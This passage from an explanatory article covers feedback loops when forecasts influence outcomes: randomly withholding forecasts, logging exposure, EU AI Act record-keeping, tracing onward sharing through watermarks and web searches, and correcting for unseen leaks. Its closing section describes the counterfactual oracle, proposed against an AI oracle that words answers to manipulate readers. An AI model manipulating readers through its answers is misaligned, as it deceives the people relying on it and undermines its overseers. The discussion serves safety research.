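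Manapat also warns that the cases must be independent. A fraudster whose payment fails will try again, so Manapat recommends a single random draw for the whole checkout session. Forecasting services need the same rule because they update their forecasts. Suppose a service updates its ferry forecast daily and withholds each update with a 20% chance. After ten days, the chance that all ten updates were withheld is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. To get unexposed outcomes, the service should draw once for each question, or for each group of closely related questions, and keep that result until the outcome is known.

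### Random results at Pinterest, and a warning from Google

Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, trained its first model for ranking related images using clicks and saves from before it had a ranking model. When its engineers later trained a new model with the same features on more recent data, they couldn't beat the old one. Liu, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *Related Pins at Pinterest*, suspected a feedback loop, because the recent logs covered only images that the old model had ranked highly.

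The engineers began answering a small percentage of requests with a random sample of candidate images in random order. They showed each user such results only occasionally, to limit the harm to any one person. Models trained on this small sample did better than models trained on the biased data. The paper doesn't report how much better, but the result supports exclusion, since the engineers left most of their data out of training and still got better models.

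Muralidharan, Cardin and colleagues at Google report worse results in *Causality in machine learning*. They consider a system in which 1% of the data are randomised, and find that training on the randomised data alone performs poorly because there is too little of it. Giving it a large weight hardly helps, since this effectively discards the other 99%. They prefer to use the randomised data mainly to measure how much a prominent position increases a story's readership, and the rest to make that measurement less noisy.

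The amount of data probably explains part of the disagreement. Pinterest handled tens of thousands of requests per second, so even a small share of them made a large training set. A forecasting service that withholds 5% of 5,000 forecasts has only 250 outcomes to train on. It could instead follow Google's approach and train on all 5,000, with an extra input for whether it published the forecast. It would use the random draws to estimate the effect of that input, then set it to "withheld" when making new forecasts. But this would work only if the service could describe how the effect of publication varies between questions, and 250 outcomes are too few to learn much about that.

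### How much damage logging errors do

Agarwal and colleagues measured the damage from several logging errors by introducing them into a day of MSN data. They trained a model on 80% of the data and compared its estimated performance in training with its performance on the other 20%. With a correct log, the two estimates agreed to within 5%.

| Error | Simulation | Factor by which the estimates differed |
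|---|---|---|
| Fast outcomes arrive first | Clicks on the two most popular stories moved ahead of the rest | 1.3 |
| Wrong probability | Another story replaced the chosen one in 10% of cases | 3.0 |
| Choice used as an input | Extra feature marking the chosen story | 8.7 |
| Input changed after the choice | Browsing history reset in 20% of cases | 1.2 |
| Input missing | Demographic details removed | 2.4 |

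The numbers come from one website, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen elsewhere. However, the Microsoft team had encountered the last four errors in real deployments.

The wrong probabilities arose because MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, for example when news breaks, which can override the model's choice. A typical log then contains the editors' story beside the probability of the story the model picked. Bottou's *Learning to Interact* also gives the logging of outcomes instead of decisions as an example of a faulty log.

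The same error would be serious for a forecasting service. In the earlier example of 500 prominent and 500 obscure questions, the service publishes 90% of the prominent forecasts, and the correct weighted average is 40%. Suppose editors pull 45 of the 450 prominent forecasts randomly selected for publication, and the log records only that nobody saw them. The log now contains 95 withheld prominent questions instead of 50, each with a weight of 10. Even if the pulled forecasts are typical, so that 60% of those 95 questions (57) end in yes, the weighted average over all 1,000 questions rises to (57 × 10 + 100)/1,000, or 67%. Self-normalising, which divides by the total weight of 1,450, would still give about 46%.

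The operator can avoid this by using the draw's result to decide which questions to exclude from training. If the draw selected a forecast for publication, its question stays out of the training set even if an editor later pulled the forecast. Publishing a forecast that the draw had withheld does more harm, because the service loses an unexposed outcome and the logged probability can't correct for the loss. Editors should therefore decide before the draw which forecasts they will publish regardless of its result. The log can then give those forecasts a propensity of 1, correctly showing that their questions had no chance of producing an unexposed outcome.

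The largest error in the table came from giving the model information it wouldn't have when making a real choice. A forecasting service could make the same mistake by repeating its web searches when it retrains. If it searches again in June for news about the ferry line, it may find articles about the closure, or articles that quote its own forecast. The log therefore needs a copy of what the model read, because a linked page may change. Microsoft's engineers had the same problem with features stored as references to a database that other programs kept updating.

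A log should include the version of each input as well as its value, because changing how an input is produced can cause trouble even when the change is an improvement. Liu and colleagues explain that fixing a bug in how Pinterest categorises images can make its recommendations worse, since the existing model learned from the faulty categories. TrackRevenue, an advertising company that used the Decision Service, changed how it collected click statistics, which contributed to a delay of several weeks in getting consistent results.

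Microsoft's engineers could find many errors by replaying the system's choices. The system generates its random numbers from each request's key and the application's name, and it records which model it used, so a replay should match the original exactly. If it doesn't, the first difference shows where something went wrong, such as data that never arrived. A forecasting service could also replay the random draws that decide publication, but it could rarely replay the forecasts.

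### Assigned, delivered and seen

Experiment platforms such as Facebook's PlanOut distinguish assigning someone to a version of a page from exposing them to it, because many people never open the page. A forecast has three such stages. The random draw *assigns* it to be published or withheld, the service *delivers* it to an inbox, website or trading program, and a reader may or may not *see* it.

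Operators usually have to guess what people saw. When Pinterest trained on ordinary user sessions, it kept each image a user clicked or saved, plus the two images just before it, assuming the user had probably seen those too. An email service can count how many people open a message, but the count is unreliable because some email programs load messages automatically and others block the tracking.

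For building a training set, assignment matters most because it is the only stage with a known probability. People are more likely to open an emailed forecast about a ferry line that is already having problems. If an operator treated unopened forecasts as unexposed, the unexposed group would be mostly about lines that were running normally, and the log contains no probability that could correct for this.

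Delivery records are still useful for finding leaks. A Pinterest component remembered which images people had liked and promoted them to other users, and Liu and colleagues warn that it could carry the results of an experiment into the control group. A forecasting service could similarly withhold a forecast from its website but include it in a weekly summary for clients. Records of what people saw also help estimate how strongly forecasts influence events, since an email that nobody opened can't have influenced anyone.

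### Fields for a forecast log

The table below completes the record for the ferry forecast. The entries are invented, and the last column gives the purpose of each field.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Question and version | Q1174, version 2: will the line end all scheduled sailings by 30 June 2026? | Matches the label to the wording that readers saw |
| Question group | Regional ferries, group 31 | Gives related questions the same draw |
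| Model version | Version 2 | Identifies the model whose influence the label may contain |
| Evidence | Copies of 14 web pages, saved 3 March 2026, 06:40 | Gives the next model only what was known at the time |
| Forecast and wording | 0.35, "about a one in three chance of closing" | Records what readers responded to |
| Propensity | 0.80 | Determines the weight |
| Random seed | Group 31, newsletter | Lets an auditor repeat the draw |
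| Result of draw | Publish | Decides whether the label can enter training |
| Override | None | Reveals choices that the propensity doesn't describe |
| Time sent | 3 March 2026, 07:00 | Shows whether exposure came before the event |
| Audience | Travel newsletter subscribers, 412 people | Shows who could have acted |
| Channel | Email | Helps to trace leaks and compare routes |
| Delivered and opened | 405 delivered, 188 opened | Helps to estimate the strength of influence |
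| Known actions | Tour operator moved its bookings on 20 March | Suggests how the forecast may have had an effect |
| Event | Closed 18 May 2026 | Sets the end of the period when exposure mattered |
| Settlement | Yes, from a port authority notice, entered 2 June 2026 | Lets someone check the label |

The log needs a separate field for wording because readers may react differently to "a one in three chance of closing" and "likely to stay open", although both could describe the same forecast. The field for known actions will always be incomplete, since most passengers who book elsewhere don't tell the forecaster why. It is most useful when a single client makes the important decision, as in the conditional forecasts that Boeken and colleagues proposed.

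The following database query builds a training set from such records. It assumes one table with a row for each question and another with a row for each delivery.

```sql
SELECT q.question_id,
       q.wording,
       q.evidence,
       q.outcome,
       1.0 / (1.0 - q.propensity) AS weight
FROM   questions AS q
WHERE  q.draw_result = 'withhold'
  AND  q.propensity < 1
  AND  q.outcome IS NOT NULL
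  AND  q.deadline <= DATE '2026-06-30'
  AND  NOT EXISTS (
         SELECT 1
         FROM   deliveries AS d
         WHERE  d.question_id = q.question_id
           AND  d.sent_at < COALESCE(q.event_time, q.deadline)
       );
```

The query selects questions whose forecasts the draw withheld and gives each one the weight derived earlier. If the operator runs it on 30 July, the deadline condition gives every question at least 30 days to settle. The last condition removes questions whose forecasts leaked before the event happened or, if the event never happened, before the deadline. The ferry question is not in the result because its draw came up "publish".

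The query also removes withheld questions whose forecasts leaked or whose outcomes are unknown, and the weights don't correct for either. A second query should count these removed questions, separately for prominent and obscure ones. If a tenth of the withheld forecasts on prominent questions leaked and almost none of those on obscure questions did, the training set would again contain too few prominent questions.

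### The privacy of readers

The query doesn't use any reader's name. Names help with other tasks, such as judging whether a reader could have affected the event or finding out who shared a forecast.

Broad audience classes keep most readers anonymous, but they can fail to protect the readers with the most power over an event, because those readers tend to be few. "Newsletter subscribers, 412 people" identifies nobody, while "creditors of the ferry line, three people" is almost a list of names. The details most useful for studying influence are therefore also the hardest to make anonymous.

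A list of who read which forecasts can also be sensitive. Someone who follows forecasts about a rare disease may have it, and a client's choice of questions may reveal its business plans. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it no longer than necessary. An operator could store names in a separate table under coded identifiers, restrict access to that table, and reduce it to counts once the questions have settled.

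Deleting client data can damage the log. Suppose a forecast went to one client, who later asks the service to erase its data. If the service marks forecasts as exposed only when it finds a delivery record, this forecast will now look unexposed, and its outcome will enter the next training set. The service should therefore store the result of the draw and the fact of publication in the question's record, where neither identifies anyone.

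The client can also keep the detailed records. The Decision Service could run inside a customer's own cloud account, and Agarwal and colleagues mention a technical support project that chose this for privacy. Similarly, a bank that buys forecasts could keep its own list of which employees read them and report only the totals, which the forecaster would have to trust.

### What the EU AI Act requires

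The EU's AI Act has rules on logging and feedback loops, but they cover only *high-risk* systems and don't yet apply. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), did not change the wording of the articles on logs and feedback loops.

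Most public forecasting services would probably fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses that include safety components in transport, credit scoring, exam scoring and sorting job applications. The rules would cover the bank that forecasts loan defaults, and perhaps a school system that uses forecasts to decide which students get help. A newsletter that forecasts the closure of a ferry line does not seem to fit any of the examples.

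The most relevant rule is Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and mitigate any feedback loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use differ from its training data.

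A bank that retrains on defaults its own forecasts helped to cause has a loop of this kind. Without a record of which forecasts its loan officers used, it would struggle to show that it had dealt with the problem. Article 15(4) therefore gives the bank a good reason to keep exposure records, but the article doesn't mention them, and the bank could try to comply in some other way. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it in private and releases a new version every few months, since the developer could argue that each version is fixed.

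The EU AI Act's *Article 12*, "Record-Keeping", requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require any system to log who received an output, through which channel or with what probability.

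Article 19, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise. Six months is too short for many forecasts. If a question takes a year to settle, a provider that deletes its logs after six months will have no exposure record left when the outcome is known.

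The Act doesn't override the GDPR, so a duty to keep logs doesn't permit recording every reader's name indefinitely. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, makes a narrow exception that lets developers use sensitive data, such as health information, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. It mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Developers must restrict access to the data, protect it with measures such as coded identifiers, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. For systems that aren't high-risk, the exception covers biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, so an ordinary error in ferry forecasts probably wouldn't qualify.

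Technical standards may eventually specify more about what a log should contain. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and that a European one was open for comment. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is scheduled for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk rules apply. That date may slip, since the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for the Act.

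## Observational evidence: tracking forecasts after they are passed on

The log for the ferry forecast lists 412 newsletter subscribers. It has no entry for the hotel owner who saw a subscriber's screenshot and stopped holding rooms for ferry passengers. *Onward sharing* occurs when the first recipients of a forecast pass it on, and the service that issued the forecast usually can't see it.

Some forms of sharing leave a recognisable copy, such as a screenshot or a news report that quotes the number. Others reword the forecast or pass on its influence without repeating it. A consultant may turn "35%" into "a real risk of closure" in a briefing. A trader may bet on closure, which raises a prediction market's odds. Another company's language model may find the newsletter in a web search and adjust its own forecast. Copies can also go out of date. If the service lowers its forecast to 20% in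 April, an earlier screenshot still shows 35%.

### Errors in one direction

A delivery record is good evidence that a forecast went to someone, but a missing record is much weaker evidence that it reached nobody. Excluding a forecast that was sent but never read throws away a usable label, whereas if the log lists a forecast as unexposed when people did see it, an influenced label enters the training set as a clean one.

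Random withholding makes the second mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out. An employee may mention a withheld forecast to a friend, or a client may ask the same model the same question and get nearly the same answer. The problem is larger for operators who don't randomise, because they may count a forecast as unexposed when its only recipients seem unable to affect the event. Those recipients might be three analysts at an investment fund, who may then talk to the ferry line's creditors.

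The resulting bias is easy to derive. Let Y₀ be the share of events that happen when nobody has seen a forecast, Y₁ the share that happen when people have, and q the share of supposedly unexposed cases that were in fact exposed. The operator then observes

(1 − q) × Y₀ + q × Y₁ = Y₀ + q × (Y₁ − Y₀).

The estimate is therefore off by q times the effect of exposure. If exposure raises the rate from 60% to 80% and q is 0.2, the operator will measure a rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%. Collecting more cases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to 60%.

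When effects vary between questions, the relevant effect is the average among the questions whose forecasts leaked. This average could be smaller than the effect of direct publication, because people may trust a second-hand number less. It could also be larger, because people tend to pass on forecasts about outcomes they can influence.

Leaks also make a forecast's influence harder to detect. In the example, they reduce the difference between published and withheld questions from 20 points to 16. In general, they multiply the difference by 1 − q, so the number of questions needed to detect it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − q)². When q is 0.2, the test for a five-point influence needs about 4,900 questions instead of about 3,100.

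Reweighting makes leaks more harmful, because prominent forecasts probably leak most and their withheld questions carry the largest weights. In the earlier example of 500 prominent and 500 obscure questions, if 30% of the withheld prominent forecasts leaked but only 2% of the withheld obscure ones, the unweighted average of the withheld questions would rise from 24% to 24.8%. The weighted average would rise from 40% to 43.1%. Weighting would still give the better answer in this example.

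### Market odds in the news

Prediction markets offer the best view of how forecasts spread, because the prices and many of the articles that quote them are public. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) collected 6,990 English-language articles from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned prediction-market venues. They used a language model to help find 1,582 sentences that quoted market odds.

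They then looked at 44,976 sudden price moves of at least five percentage points, each with heavy trading in one direction. News articles quoted the market's odds within seven days of only about 1.4% of these moves. The rate was 0.55% for the least prominent fifth of markets and 6.93% for the most prominent fifth. A market's earlier trading volume predicted a citation far better than the size of the move did.

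A market was also cited about a third more often after such a move than in its ordinary weeks. Ibrahim and Zaki avoid calling this an effect of the price, since the same news could influence both traders and journalists.

Their figures suggest how a private forecast could become public without anyone quoting it. In markets where they could measure the relationship, a five-point move was typically accompanied by about $22,000 of net trading, or about $57,000 in the most prominent fifth of markets. A single client acting on a private forecast could trade that much. The log would show one recipient, while newspaper readers would see only that the odds had risen. Many markets are also thinly traded. *Most Americans oppose election betting* (Sataua, 2026) cites an analysis that found fewer than 100 active trading accounts in 80% of Polymarket's markets on the 2026 congressional races.

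News organisations now display odds far more routinely than they did for most of the period Ibrahim and Zaki studied. CNN and CNBC made deals with Kalshi in December 2025. Rupar and Legum (2026) counted in *How Kalshi infects the news* that, by early July, CNN had featured Kalshi's odds in at least 115 segments and CNBC had published 58 articles that did little more than report that a Kalshi market existed. CBS News said in September that it would add live Kalshi prices to its coverage of the midterm elections. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed to carry Polymarket's odds, according to PYMNTS's *Dow Jones Consumer Platforms to Feature Polymarket’s Prediction Market Data*.

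Search products show the odds too. In *Google Finance adds AI features for research, earnings and more*, Dunnette (2025) announced that users could type a question, such as what GDP growth would be, and see the current probabilities from Kalshi and Polymarket. In *Yahoo Finance Ended Its Polymarket Data Hub in April*, Tupikova (2026) reported that Yahoo Finance took down its Polymarket page in April 2026, six months after launching it. Because such displays can be removed, a service needs dated records of them to determine what its readers could see on a given day.

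This limits what withholding a forecast can achieve. If a service withholds a 62% forecast for an election while television viewers see market odds of 60%, the outcome is free of the service's own influence but not of the market's. The label shows what happens when the service publishes nothing, which is the right label for retraining its model, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had published a forecast. And if the service's clients helped to move the odds to 60%, the label still includes some of the service's influence.

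None of these counts show that public odds change events. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that they can, because a public number lets people act on what they think others believe. On this account, donors, party officials and journalists respond much more strongly than ordinary voters, and lasting price moves should matter more than brief ones. On Polymarket, Donald Trump's odds rose by about 11 points after the June 2024 presidential debate, but only two points of that rise remained four hours later. They rose by a similar amount after the assassination attempt in July, and that rise lasted.

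Nechepurenko predicts that the July move had more influence, but the paper measures only prices, not how anyone responded. If the theory is right, a forecast that reaches ten donors could matter more than one that reaches ten thousand voters, so the number of readers would be a poor measure of exposure.

### Influence on other forecasters

People may also see a forecast much like the withheld one by asking another company's AI. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether AI systems make the same forecasting errors and whether those errors have spread to people.

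Spiro gave 568 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each question, the error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and removing the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the average to 0.78. Spiro compares these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to one oracle with some noise.

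That conclusion seems too strong. Every model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome, so errors can be highly correlated just because some events surprise everyone. If one model said 50% for every question and another said 30%, their errors would have a correlation of 1. The paper's accuracy figures and correlations imply that two models' forecasts for the same question typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points, so a reader who got GPT-4o's forecast instead of Claude's often got a substantially different number. These models are now old, and more accurate ones may agree more closely.

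To look for influence on people, Spiro used 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023 to see whether it had moved towards the AI models' forecasts. It had, with a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.007). But human and AI forecasts can both move towards the truth as evidence accumulates. After Spiro controlled for the eventual outcome, the community's estimated movement towards the AI forecast was 0.023 of the gap between them, or about half a point for a 20-point gap. This was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

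This is weak evidence that AI forecasts had no influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but the reported standard error implies about 1,300 for the usual 80% power. A more basic problem is that nobody could have consulted GPT-4o or the other two models in February 2023, before their release. The test could detect influence only if ChatGPT's forecasts at the time resembled those of its successors. Metaculus users also had little reason to copy the models, because they are unusually skilled and were much more accurate.

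Spiro's last test shows why a service can't conclude that an analyst read its forecasts just because the analyst's own forecasts closely match them. The test compared the topics on which people and models tended to give probabilities that were too high. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, though this covers only five topics. People can't have copied models they had no access to, so the models had probably learned human habits from their training text. For questions settled later, the correlation was −0.28, but with only 60 questions the change could easily be chance.

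### Forecasts that reach other models

Language models can pick up forecasts from their training data or through web searches. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, raise this as a problem for comparing AI forecasters with human ones. Many test questions come from prediction platforms, where people have often been posting odds and reasons for years. For example, users of the platform Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds the page for that question can match the human forecast by copying it.

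Paleka and colleagues support the argument with examples but don't measure how often models copy the crowd's forecast. As a remedy, they propose giving the model that forecast openly and scoring how much the model improves on it.

People can also be exposed to a forecast this way. If another company's model reads the 35% ferry forecast and gives its own users a forecast of 40%, those users are responding partly to a forecast they never saw. The first service can't log this, but the second can if it stores its model's searches and results, as FutureWorld does. Such records would at least show which outside forecasts went into a service's own, and they would help when several forecasters learn from outcomes that the others influenced.

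Forecasts copied into web text can also return as training data in their own right. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed a model whose answers people post online, where its developers later collect them with fresh human-labelled data. Suppose each round adds m human-labelled examples and k examples labelled by the model, and that training shifts the model's bias away from that of its data by at most δ. They prove that the total shift never exceeds

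((m + k)/m) × δ,

provided that δ doesn't grow as the data set does. If nine in ten new examples come from the model, the limit is 10δ. So a steady supply of human data keeps the drift within bounds, but a developer who can't tell which examples came from the model can't calculate those bounds. The theorem also covers only copied answers, not outcomes that a forecast has changed.

### Content credentials

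A *content credential* is a signed record, attached to a media file, of where the file came from and how it was edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A forecasting service could publish the ferry forecast as a chart and put the forecast's number and time of issue in the chart's credential. If the chart later appeared on a news site with the credential intact, anyone could confirm its source.

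According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the only guarantee claimed in the C2PA specifications is that software can detect tampering with the credential and changes to certain parts of the file. The credential travels with the file but doesn't send back a record of who opened it.

Credentials also rarely survive sharing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove them. The AI Incident Database reproduces a test in which The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight major social platforms, and all eight removed the credential. A file can lose its credential even before it is shared. In a quick test described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its credential when saved with the download button, but lost it when saved by right-clicking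 and choosing "Save as".

Platforms could read a credential or watermark on upload and show a label. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes an audit of more than 200 AI-generated images and videos posted to platforms that had publicly promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The platforms have made no such promise to recognise a forecaster's charts.

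An investigator can conclude almost nothing from a missing credential. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* explains that its checking tool draws no firm conclusion when it finds no signal, because someone may have removed the signal. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing credential would be suspicious only if nearly all content carried credentials. Credentials therefore have the same one-way error as the exposure log, because they can confirm some leaks but cannot rule out others.

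Invisible watermarks and fingerprints hold up better for images. An invisible watermark is embedded in the picture itself, while a *fingerprint* is a compact description of the picture that a service can store and compare with later copies. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reports that watermarks survive more changes than credentials do, and that a watermark can point back to a lost credential. Not every image has this backup. In the test files for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a picture from the image generator Grok had a C2PA credential but neither a visible watermark nor SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Fingerprints look more practical for a forecasting service, since the service has the original charts and only needs to find copies. Neither method can track a forecast that someone retypes as text, such as "35%" in a message.

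### Watermarked text and individual wording

A text watermark relies on a language model having more than one possible next word. In a common design, a secret key marks half of the possible words as favoured at each step, and the model picks favoured words more often than it otherwise would. A detector with the key counts the favoured words. Ordinary text of n words contains about n/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √n/2.

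Suppose 70% of the words in a 200-word forecast report are favoured. That is 140 words, 5.7 standard deviations above the average of 100 for ordinary text, so a false alarm is very unlikely. Now suppose a consultant paraphrases the report and replaces two-thirds of the words. If half of the new words are favoured, the count falls to about 113, or 1.9 standard deviations above average. Ordinary text scores that high about 3% of the time, which is far too often for a detector that checks thousands of articles.

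A watermark is even harder to detect in a short extract. Even if the watermark favours all eight words of "about a one in three chance of closing", one in 256 unwatermarked phrases of that length would also match by chance. The number can't carry a watermark of this kind, because the model has no acceptable alternative to "35%". A watermark also normally identifies the model that wrote a text, not the recipient who shared it.

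A service can identify which subscriber passed on a forecast by sending each one slightly different wording. If the email has nine places where either of two phrases would work, such as "may close" or "could close", the service can write 2⁹ = 512 versions, enough for all 412 subscribers. If a newspaper quotes only a passage with three of those choices, about 52 subscribers remain possible sources, and if it paraphrases the passage, all 412 remain possible.

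The service could vary the number instead and send some readers 34% and others 36%. A small difference survives paraphrasing, but it is lost if a journalist rounds the number to "about a third". The service would also be giving some readers a number slightly different from its actual forecast, and the log would have to record which version each person received. For most public forecasts, the loss of privacy from identifying individual sharers probably outweighs the benefit. The method makes more sense for a confidential forecast with a few dozen recipients, where a single leak could matter.

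### Searching the web for a forecast

A service can also search news sites and social media for its name, its numbers and its questions. This finds paraphrases that watermarks miss, but the service then has to work out which forecast each sentence refers to. Ibrahim and Zaki could match 918 of their 1,582 sentences (58%) to a specific market. Many of the rest referred only to "betting markets" in general.

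The matches were reliable. Two people independently checked a sample of 303 sentences, and each judged that the model had picked the right market at least 96% of the time. But the sample contained only sentences the model had flagged, so it doesn't show how many the model missed. Text searches also miss much of what people say on television. The study found only 13 sentences in two years that quoted identifiable Kalshi odds, and a similar search today would miss any of CNN's Kalshi segments without a published transcript. Such searches also miss private messages, paywalled articles and conversations.

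Search results can also have the wrong date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limiting the results to January to September 2024. They got a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Someone had presumably updated the page without changing its date. An operator who trusted such a date could conclude that a forecast was published months earlier than it was, or that it preceded an event it actually followed. Saving a dated copy of each page when the search finds it avoids this.

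None of these tools can show whether a reader acted on the forecast. The hotel owner might have seen the screenshot and ignored it, or stopped holding rooms because of a bad winter. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that measuring influence would require changing what people see while the news stays the same, for example by randomising which odds editors see or by comparing newsrooms that adopted the odds at different times. Tracing can improve the estimate of q, but measuring the size of the effect requires comparisons like these.

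### Estimates that allow for unseen sharing

Since tracing will always miss some sharing, an operator can instead group forecasts into *audience classes* by how far they are likely to spread. The classes might be forecasts with no outside recipients, those sent to a few clients, those sent to clients who trade on public markets, and those on questions that journalists already follow. The operator should assign the class before the outcome is known, using both the recipient list and the question's prominence. In Ibrahim and Zaki's data, citation rates differed by a factor of more than 12 between the least and most prominent markets. Those rates are for market prices, so they are a better guide to the ratio of q between classes than to its level in any one class.

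Another option is to use only outcomes from before a question's forecast first appears in public. Suppose an operator has forecasts of whether each of 100 ferry lines will close, and 20 lines have closed by the end of April, when the forecasts become public. The operator should shorten the question for all 100 to "will it close by the end of April?", which gives 20 yes labels and 80 no labels, all from before the forecasts were public. Keeping only the questions that had settled by then would cause delay bias, because lines still running can't yet count as a "no" on the original question, so only the 20 yes labels would remain.

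The shortened question is less useful to someone who wants a forecast for June. The cut-off can also introduce bias if journalists quote a forecast because the ferry line is getting into trouble. The date of first appearance would then depend on how the line was doing, and the clean period would end early for the lines in the most trouble. Where possible, the operator should use a date set in advance, such as a scheduled publication.

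The remaining uncertainty calls for a *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the calculation for a range of plausible values of q. Let s be the strength of second-hand exposure relative to direct exposure, so that s = 0.5 means half the effect. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

Y₀ = (observed rate − sq × Y₁)/(1 − sq).

The operator can estimate Y₁ from published questions, provided that a random draw decided which ones to publish. For an observed rate of 64% and a Y₁ of 80%, the corrected rates are:

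| Share exposed without a record (q) | Second-hand exposure as strong as direct | Half as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 0.1 | 62.2% | 63.2% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 62.2% |
| 0.3 | 57.1% | 61.2% |
| 0.4 | 53.3% | 60.0% |

The operator needs to know only the product of s and q. Traced leaks set a lower limit on q. To estimate how many leaks the search misses, the service could take 100 forecasts that it knows newspapers have quoted and count how many the search finds. If it finds half of them, and searches for withheld forecasts find copies of 5%, then about 10% probably appeared in print. Private sharing adds to this figure by an amount the operator can only guess.

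The operator can also calculate how large q would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the service would revise its model only if the true rate were below 55%. If second-hand exposure is as strong as direct exposure, q would have to exceed 0.36 for the rate to be that low. Such a high q is implausible for obscure questions whose forecasts never left the service, but quite possible for an election forecast that clients trade on.

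## Rules that keep publicly answered questions out of retraining

The strictest published rule is to learn from a forecast only if nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed it in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. They feared that a very capable oracle might word its answers to manipulate readers. The rule also keeps influenced outcomes out of the training data of an ordinary forecaster that would not manipulate its readers.

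### The counterfactual oracle

Each time someone asks the oracle a question, there is a small chance of an *erasure event*, in which nobody sees the answer. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and scores it with a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

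where F is the quantity they asked about, o is the oracle's answer, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise.

The oracle can earn a reward only in erasure events, so its best answer is the value of F it expects if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a causal diagram where no path leads from the actual world, in which people do read answers, to the reward.

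One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's two conditions is that the automatic system must be able to settle the question after an erasure. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, the oracle can learn from an erasure only if doctors then test the treatment without having seen the answer. A forecasting service would have the same difficulty with questions about whether a research project will succeed, if the project gets funding only after a favourable forecast.

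The other condition is that nobody may ask a second oracle an erased question. Otherwise, the first oracle would learn from an outcome that the second oracle's answer may have influenced. In a forecasting service, the second oracle could easily be the next version of the same model, or the same model answering a reworded question.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the oracle's planning model. Users always get their answers, but the oracle must predict what would happen if nobody read them. An operator who has never withheld a forecast has little data for training a model to make that prediction.

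Armstrong and O'Rourke tried their design on 26 invented companies, whose profits would be 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw a forecast. A published forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because the company then earned 70% of what it would have earned without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network trained only on erasure events learned to predict the profits.

The oracle's error fell to zero on erased questions but not on published ones. A company that would have earned 6 received a forecast of 6 and then earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. By the same formula, every company earned 30% more than its forecast, so the average squared error was about 19, or a typical miss of 4.4. Anyone who judged the oracle by its published forecasts would think it mediocre, although it had learned exactly what its designers wanted. The experiment only checks the logic, since the researchers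 chose the strength of the influence and the profits had no random variation.

### Retraining on published profits

Suppose the researchers had instead retrained the network on the profits of companies whose forecasts they had published. For the company that would have earned 6, the profit after a forecast of f is 4.2 + 0.6f.

| Version | Forecast | Profit after publication |
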